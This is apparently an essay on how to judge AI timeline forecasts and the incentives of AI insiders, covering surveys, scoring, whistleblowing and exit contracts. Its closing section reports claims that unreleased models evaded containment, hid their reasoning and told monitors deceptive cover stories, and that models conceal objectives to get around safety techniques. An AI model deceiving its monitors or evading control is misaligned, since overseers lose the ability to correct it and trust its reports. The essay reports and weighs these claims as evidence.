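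Bouchard's second criticism led to a correction. The survey had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030. The report presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that progress wouldn't be rapid could still have answered 23%, if they expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. Bouchard compared this to an election, where a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In December 2025 the institute changed the report to say that experts expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

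In LEAP, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 40% by 2050, so it would be an overstatement to say that experts expect AGI by then. LEAP defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals at almost all of their non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. None of the four chief executives' predictions included a definition nearly that precise.

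### How the choice of cases decides whether leaders look right

Todd's October 2026 review compared several groups' predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. It found that progress was much faster than superforecasters and the public had predicted, faster than AI experts had predicted, and only slightly slower than company leaders had predicted. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what leaders said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

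Amodei's prediction about code fits the rule if it was about Anthropic. But 18 months is three times six months, so "slightly" may be wrong for longer predictions. Amodei predicted Nobel-level models two to four years after March 2025. Adding a year would move that to between 2028 and 2030, while tripling the wait would move it to between 2031 and 2037. A record of six-month predictions can't show which correction to use.

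The choice of predictions also affects Todd's results. Researchers and superforecasters have taken surveys in which everyone answered the same questions, and Todd used several of them. No such survey covers chief executives, so anyone scoring their predictions has to choose statements from speeches and interviews and decide what each one meant, as the Redwood author did with the 90%.

The period also favours bullish forecasters. When the 18 months started, AI had recently begun to improve faster, and Todd admits that it was unclear then whether this would last. Forecasters who assumed a return to the older trend predicted too little progress, but they would have looked accurate if that trend had returned. Many of the questions were also about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where growth has been very rapid. Most forecasters correctly expected little change in GDP and employment by now.

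Todd also had a stake in finding that almost everyone underestimated AI, because critics had accused him of falling for chief executives' hype when he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. But he judges his own forecasts harshly. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027. AI solved one in September 2026, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86. The median researcher in a December 2024 survey had expected this in about 2054, so the example did not have to be carefully chosen to show forecasters expecting progress too late.

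*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), AI Forecast Ledger's online list of what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI, gives almost the opposite impression. By September 2026, it had settled five predictions and graded one as a hit. The four misses were Amodei's 90% prediction, Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists.

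The predictions that get the most attention are mostly extreme ones with short deadlines, so a list of them will contain many misses. For example, a chief executive might make 20 predictions. Fifteen extend a measured trend, and 12 of those come true. The other five are sweeping claims, and one comes true. The executive would score 20% on a list of the most publicized predictions and 80% on a review of the measurable ones. The overall score is 65%, but nobody would publish it because there was no record of all 20 predictions.

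Scoring predictions can be as arbitrary as choosing which ones to score. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The Ledger scored him on whether the number of radiologists fell, and it rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. That increase shows he gave bad career advice, but not whether software read scans better than people in 2021.

The one hit, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, comes from a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. When they recorded it in 2022, Yudkowsky gave the event a chance of at least 16%, and Christiano 8%. A 16% forecast has a Brier score of 0.71 here. Yudkowsky was closer than Christiano, and much closer than the tournament's superforecasters, who gave it 2.3%. But he hadn't predicted that it would happen, which a list of only hits and misses doesn't show.

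### One disagreement behind two dates

Probabilities are better than hits and misses, but they leave out people's reasons, which an interview can bring out. On 27 November 2026, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo co-wrote AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Erdil works at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026) writes in the introduction that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence (AI that is more competent than any human expert) in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

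The 13-year gap is partly misleading because the two dates are for different events. Kokotajlo was also more guarded at the start of the conversation than the introduction suggests. He called it "slightly more likely than not" that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and added that it might be 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would probably accelerate a lot after that. If he gives automation in 2027 a 55% chance, and superintelligence a 70% chance of following by the end of that year, the chance of both is about 39%.

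Patel found that Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed more than he had expected. They differed mainly on whether an intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought even 20% was high enough to need a serious plan.

Erdil traced his disagreement with Kokotajlo to a single assumption about how long AI can keep improving AI on a fixed supply of computing power. Kokotajlo thinks this could well continue for a long time, perhaps producing ten years' worth of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to expect that, and that the improvement may stall much earlier.

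In a disagreement like this, a small difference in probability can produce a large difference in median dates. Say two people agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2028 if the loop takes off and around 2045 if it doesn't. If one gives the loop a 55% chance and the other 45%, their median dates are about 17 years apart. A survey that recorded only the dates would hide how closely they agree. An interviewer can ask what would have to be true for the other date to be right.

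Both men's current forecasts can also be compared with their earlier ones. In *AI Timelines*, a written discussion from November 2023, Kokotajlo's median estimate for when 99% of fully remote jobs would be automated was 2027, four years away, and Erdil's was 2063, 40 years away. Kokotajlo has stayed close to his date. Erdil now gives 2040 for full automation, which sounds at least as hard. His estimate has therefore probably moved more than 20 years earlier in three years, though someone who heard only the 2026 conversation would think his scepticism had been steady.

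### Patel's change of mind

Patel (2026) also revises his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November. He writes that earlier in the year he would probably have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

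His recollection of his earlier view covers less than a year, and he had published plenty to check it against. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he describes himself as one of the main people who had argued for a year and a half that AI's poor learning abilities made it less productive at work. His essay of 13 November can only be partly scored as a forecast because it gives a date but no probability.

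The essay is more useful for the argument behind the new date. Patel starts with mathematics, where AI went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. He thinks AI succeeds there because it can check its answers, try things tirelessly and combine ideas from neighbouring subjects, and he thinks AI research suits these abilities even better. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, but an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method makes training cheaper or a model smarter, which it can find out by running an experiment.

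Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. He answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without doing either. This reply is good if AI research advances mainly by trying many small ideas, but weak if it depends on somebody noticing which question matters. Because Patel explains his reasoning, someone who disagrees can see exactly which assumption to dispute, which they couldn't do if he had only changed his survey answer from the mid-2030s to 2030.

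*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people, including Christiano and the AI Futures Project (which publishes AI 2027), rethinking their timelines in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Patel, who also revised, cites the same report, so these revisions are not independent.

### Whether a good short-range record earns trust about 2040

Long-range predictions about AI have a poor history. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some dating back to the 1950s. The predictions varied widely, and the most common was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when the prediction was made. The newer predictions looked much like older ones that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but Katja Grace later traced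 that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed with her.

One remedy is to trust the people who have been right about the next year or two. Kokotajlo would do fairly well by this standard. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of predicted progress took about 18 months. AI Futures Project was grading its own scenario, but Todd, whose later count puts the pace at 70 to 90%, also ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts. It even underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

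The 2022 tournament gives little support to the idea that a good record on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. Its organisers compared people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. With at most 169 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 wouldn't have reached significance, so the organisers could have missed a weak correlation, but they would probably have detected a strong one.

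Epoch AI also found that AI Digest forecasters who expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030 scored about as well on their 2025 predictions as those who expected it later. Ajeya Cotra came third out of 421 forecasters. In the 2023 discussion with Kokotajlo and Erdil, her median forecast had been 13 years, between Kokotajlo's four and Erdil's 40.

This makes sense if people disagree about what benchmarks mean rather than about what the scores will be. Erdil could predict next year's scores perfectly and still think they are weak evidence about when AI will do everyone's job. Nothing that happened in 2025 tested whether AI can improve itself for long on a fixed supply of computing power. Until something does, a good record of predicting benchmark scores is a rather weak reason to trust someone's predictions about 2040, though it is a reason to trust their predictions of next year's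 scores.

People's estimates of small long-range probabilities also depend heavily on how they are asked. Bouchard cites an earlier Forecasting Research Institute survey about human extinction by 2100. When people answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. A listener could not use a forecasting record to decide which of those answers to believe.

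More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, the experts will have a Brier score of 0.83 and the superforecasters 0.98, both very poor. If he hasn't, both groups will score below 0.01, and the result will show almost nothing about which group understood AI better.

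## What insiders stand to gain, and how to test whether it matters

Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 yet, so listeners often judge the forecaster's motives instead. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, were "gambling with our lives". Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, predicted that Coxon would probably have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, pointed out that he had probably given up shares worth millions of dollars. These two remarks about Coxon's interests lead to opposite conclusions about whether to believe him.

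### Which way each incentive pushes

| Incentive | What it encourages people to say |
|---|---|
| Shares and fundraising | AI is powerful and improving fast, and nothing has stalled |
| Recruitment | This company is close to AGI and more careful than its rivals |
| Credit for past ideas | "I saw it coming" |
| Regulation | The danger is great, if new rules would shut out rivals; the danger is small, if they would bind the speaker's own company |
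| Confidentiality | Nothing about failed training runs or unreleased models |
| Legal exposure when selling shares | Every imaginable risk, and no firm promises |
| Academic standing and grants | Today's methods have limits, and other lines of research still matter |

These incentives conflict even within one company. An AI executive who says the next model is very dangerous might impress investors and attract safety researchers, but might also frighten customers and bring in regulators. Critics could attribute that claim or its opposite to self-interest, so they can't predict what insiders will say unless they specify the incentive and the direction of the bias.

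Alexander lists three cynical theories about why AI companies warn of extinction: they want to make their product sound impressive, to distract from nearer problems such as plagiarism and water use, or to get rules that only big companies can meet. If the warnings are advertising, they should be strongest in front of customers and investors. If they are a distraction, they should become more frequent when criticism about plagiarism increases. If companies want to shut out rivals, they should support rules that burden smaller firms and oppose rules that mainly burden themselves.

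A company that sells shares to the public has another motive to describe risks, because the law requires it to disclose what could go wrong. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing of October 2026 devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the section in the filing from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, has 50,400 words, and few people consider quantum computers a threat to civilisation. The length of such a section may therefore reflect lawyers' caution more than the dangers of the technology.

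Anthropic also told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026) adds that the company admitted it was unclear whether its spending on safety would pay off. These statements support the idea that warning people about AI can hurt a company, but a careful lawyer would include them anyway.

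Some people in the industry gain by dismissing the danger. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups amplified much of the online criticism of Coxon and others like him, and that they have their own reasons for wanting AI left unregulated. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings.

Academics' stakes get less attention. A professor whose methods would become obsolete if scaling succeeded has a reason to doubt that it will, and one who studies the dangers of AI has a reason to think scaling will succeed. Nobody seems to have measured how much either motive matters.

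### Lying, convenient beliefs and silence

An insider who tells investors that progress is fast while believing it has stalled is lying. An insider who believes progress is fast, partly because the value of their shares depends on it, is sincere but may still be wrong. A third may know about a failed training run and not mention it. An old email could expose the lie but not the sincere mistake, because the insider would have written the same thing there. To detect the omission, a historian needs to know what the insider could have said.

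OpenAI's former exit contracts are an unusually well-documented example of how a company can silence former employees. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that the company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. A passage quoted by Willison (2024) says that anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars.

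A week later OpenAI told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and never would. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company apologised and released most of them from their promise not to disparage it, except where it had made the same promise in return.

If a company's critics are less likely than others to give interviews, the public can greatly underestimate how common criticism is. Suppose 100 people have left a company, 40 of them critical of it and 60 content. If 5% of the critics and 20% of the contented people give interviews, the public will hear from two critics and 12 contented people. Only 14% of the speakers will be critical, compared with 40% of everyone who left, even though nobody has said anything false. For this reason, the absence of complaints in interviews that former OpenAI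 employees gave before May 2024 is very weak evidence that former employees had none.

### Do experts without a stake agree?

Alexander, a blogger who helped Kokotajlo write AI 2027, disagrees with the cynics. He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as concerned as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the supposed corporate plots would be "incredibly dumb".

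To support his claim about experts, he cites AI Impacts' survey of 1,580 researchers, whom he describes as mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority. This is good evidence against the theory that companies invented the worry, because most respondents had no AI company to promote.

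Alexander doesn't compare the two groups, so this isn't evidence that they are equally concerned. Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, but someone can doubt explosive growth and still think AI is dangerous. Sarma and colleagues caution that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent those who are optimistic about the field's potential. Even researchers with no shares in OpenAI may like to think that they work on the most important technology in history.

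*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of 111 AI professionals, did ask people about their careers. The safety researchers mostly wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", the industry professionals' preferences were more varied, and there was little consensus within any group. If employers determined people's opinions, the industry answers would probably be more alike. But only 16% of respondents, at most 18 people, worked in industry, and the question was about what they wanted, not what they expected.

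Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks and began warning about AI in 2023. He is wrong that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, since by his own account Hinton quit a job at Google to speak out. Bengio is the better example of someone without that tie. The third winner, Yann LeCun, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. He has the clearest financial stake of the three and is the least worried, though three people is a tiny sample.

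Karpf's stronger objection is that people outside the companies may still not be independent of each other. He argues that almost everyone in AI safety belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clearer thinking, and that its members have talked each other into the same extreme conclusions. Their friendships, careers and fortunes are all tied to it. This is a fair reason not to count Christiano, Kokotajlo and Coxon as three independent witnesses, but it is much less convincing when applied to hundreds of academics who happened to publish at the same conferences.

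### Did the belief come before the stake?

Alexander's best evidence on this is a 62-page record of a conversation about strategy between Dario Amodei, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, dated 27 October 2013. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei didn't work in technology. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he mainly worked on safety, in a team of two that was about to become three. He also worried that companies would race to build AGI and neglect safety. So Amodei can't have invented these concerns in 2026 to sell Anthropic's shares.

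The obvious reply is that people with these beliefs chose to found the companies. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) accepts that they are sincere, but argues that they use the danger to justify building AI at all, on the grounds that careless people will build it if careful people don't. Fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI to compete with DeepMind.

Alexander has defended a plan in which the more careful companies move as fast as they can, then use their lead to make AI safe. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects that this amounts to openly trying to dominate: AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first.

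A small calculation shows how much this kind of selection could matter. Suppose that in 2013 one technologist in twenty thought AI might destroy humanity, and that those who thought so were ten times as likely as the others to found an AI company. Among founders, the share who held the belief would be

(0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.34

or about a third. Nobody in this example has lied or changed their mind, and the result is the same whether or not AI is dangerous. An early date therefore rules out the theory that founders invented the belief for money, but it can't show that founders are a fair sample of informed opinion.

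Selection can also favour people who are right. The founders believed that AI would become very powerful, and their companies' success is evidence that it will. They also believed that such an AI might escape human control, but the companies' success isn't evidence for that, because a company can grow very rich before anyone finds out whether it's true.

Holding a belief before having a stake in it also doesn't show that the belief would have lasted without the stake. Amodei might have become less worried by 2026 if he had stayed in biology. One could test this by tracking the views of everyone in the 2013 conversation and comparing those who joined AI companies with those who didn't. Yudkowsky never founded an AI company and is more alarmed than Amodei, which suggests that the belief can last without shares. But he has spent his career warning about AI, so he has a stake in the belief too.

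### Does speaking cost the speaker anything?

According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign its agreement. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story. He didn't know that would happen when he refused, so his refusal is still impressive.

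A sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but it doesn't show how much they know. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, points out that Coxon seems to have worked at Anthropic for only a few months, and asks for harder evidence of what he saw there. Even if Coxon was willing to give up a fortune for his belief, he could have formed it by reading public essays.

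Insiders can also give up less by speaking out than it seems. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter demanding a "right to warn" the public. According to AIWI, which keeps records of such cases, two of the former OpenAI employees who signed now work at Anthropic, and one signatory still leads a team at Google DeepMind. Karpf's guess about Coxon's next job was therefore reasonable, although people who have since struggled to find work may be harder to notice.

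Deciding what counts as speaking against one's interest is even harder when the subject is danger. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, the media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) argues that a warning can be true and still sell the product, whether or not the speaker intends it to. He writes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle a few work emails. Jacobin calls this "criti-hype", a word Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

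These critics don't believe in a corporate plot, so Alexander's claim that one would be dumb doesn't answer them. He is right that a company trying only to sell software would take a strange risk by telling regulators that the software might kill everyone. But Serazio needs to show only that the warnings help sales, whether or not anyone planned it.

But he doesn't show that either. He has studied more than seventy television advertisements for AI, and the themes he describes include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. If companies thought that talking about extinction helped sell software, one might expect their advertisements to mention it. The heads of Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia also sell AI, and they have mostly played down the danger. Investors may respond differently from customers, and someone could test this by comparing how much companies raised before and after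 their leaders gave prominent warnings.

### Private records and the direction of errors

A private document is useful because its author wasn't trying to impress the public. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley gave the company's executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, perhaps through a coalition of AI companies working with an international body. The presentation matches what Amodei was saying publicly that year. Hedley also remembers Greg Brockman asking how the plan would help OpenAI raise money and win, but a recollection deserves less weight than the slides.

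OpenAI's private records didn't quite match its public statements about its exit contracts. When the story broke, Sam Altman wrote of the threat to take back shares, "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). Days later, Gizmodo reported that leaked documents had the signatures of Altman and other executives on them. Altman's signature shows that he had the chance to know, though he may not have read what he signed.

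Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a court declaration, saying that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Fortune (2025) notes that Markov now works at Anthropic, a competitor. A false statement to a court can bring serious penalties, which is a reason to believe him, but he also has a reason to think badly of Altman.

Private records have weaknesses as well. People leak the documents that support their case, and internal presentations are also tailored to their audience. Someone asking executives for a bigger safety team may exaggerate the danger, just as someone asking investors for money may exaggerate what the product can do.

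Comparing forecasts with outcomes is a way to check for exaggeration without relying on leaks. If company leaders exaggerate to raise money, their predictions should come true later than they said. Todd's review found that this has usually happened. But people with less to gain have often made larger errors in the other direction. In a 2025 survey described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave AI at most a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and AI solved one the following year.

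Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, concludes that enthusiasts have a better record on AI's abilities than many of their critics, although he remains sceptical that superintelligence is imminent. One of his examples is Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo wrote it before he joined OpenAI, so owning the company's shares can't explain its boldness.

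An error in the expected direction still doesn't prove that money caused it. Enthusiasts in the 1960s also predicted that AI would arrive sooner than it did, and few of them owned shares. Warnings of extinction can hardly be scored. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Such forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case forecasts of 10% and 1% will both get excellent Brier scores.

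### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Field and colleagues heard several explanations for this gap, including better information inside the companies, selection (believers leave universities to join them) and commercial incentives. These three explanations predict different things about people who change jobs.

| Explanation | Views before joining a company | What should change those views |
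|---|---|---|
| Better information | Same as those of people who stay in universities | Seeing unreleased models, even without owning shares |
| Selection | Already different | Neither access nor shares |
| Incentive | Same as those of people who stay in universities | Owning shares, even without seeing the models |

The first step is to ask PhD students for their opinions before they take their first jobs, and again two years later. Suppose the students who join companies go from giving explosive growth a 50% chance to giving it 60%, while those who stay in universities go from 30% to 32%. The final gap is 28 percentage points, but 20 of those points existed before anyone changed jobs. Selection would account for those 20, and information or incentives would have to explain only the other eight.

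A company could test whether information or incentives better explain insiders' views by letting randomly chosen academics use its unreleased models for a few months without giving them any shares. If the academics' views moved closer to those of company researchers, information would be the better explanation. METR's staff went through a rough version of this experiment when they saw Anthropic's private evidence and found more acceleration than they had expected. But they were METR's own people rather than randomly chosen academics, and they may have been more open to the idea of acceleration than a typical professor.

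Former employees could supply evidence about incentives, because many keep their shares after they lose access to new models. If their opinions changed after they sold the shares, while those of similar people who kept them didn't, that would suggest the shares had influenced their opinions. A simpler check would be to ask company researchers the same question, randomly assigning some to answer anonymously and others by name. Comparing the answers would show whether they were saying what they believed, though not why they believed it.

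The three explanations can also be true at once. Someone might join a company because they expect explosive growth, see a model that strengthens that belief, and then find it easier to ignore contrary evidence because they own shares. A single interview could not separate these influences, and the person probably couldn't either.

### What anonymous employees say about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources. It reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The sources said that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or gave their human monitors a deceptive cover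 story. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

Anonymity lets people say such things at much lower risk to their jobs, and the law gives them only limited help if they use their names. A California law in force since January 2026 expressly protects only employees who work on risk assessment, safety management or incident response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* describes a right to report catastrophic risks to internal or external authorities.

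A podcast is not an authority, but Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* describes the law more broadly, as also banning confidentiality agreements that would stop employees from speaking publicly. An engineer who wanted to discuss an unreleased model in an interview would need a lawyer to say which reading is right, and one who doesn't work on safety might not be protected at all.

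Anonymity also makes almost every test of motive impossible. Readers can't look up what a source thought before joining the company, whether they own shares, or how their earlier forecasts turned out. A source who owns shares might gain from a story about astonishingly powerful models. Readers have to rely on the reporter's judgement that her sources are in a position to know.

The number of sources is less informative than it seems. Mills describes them as familiar with the internal debates, and some of them were outside the two companies. If the companies had 8,000 employees in total and 25 had spoken to her, she would have heard from about 0.3% of them. That is enough to establish that a serious dispute exists, but not to show what share of employees is on each side. Several sources may also have heard about the same alarming test from the same colleague.

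The report claims that insiders are worried and that the models can't be controlled. Two dozen people are good witnesses to their colleagues' worry, but the second claim needs test results, and Mills gives none. The report doesn't include success rates, describe the tests or name the models.

The companies' replies didn't settle this. Neither company confirmed that its models were out of control, though they don't seem to have denied that staff were worried. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

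A document that Anthropic signed supports part of the story. Nolan reports that the company told investors in October that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". That statement, for which the company is legally responsible, makes the sources' account of hidden reasoning more believable. But it is much milder than "impossible to control", and some of the sources had probably read it.
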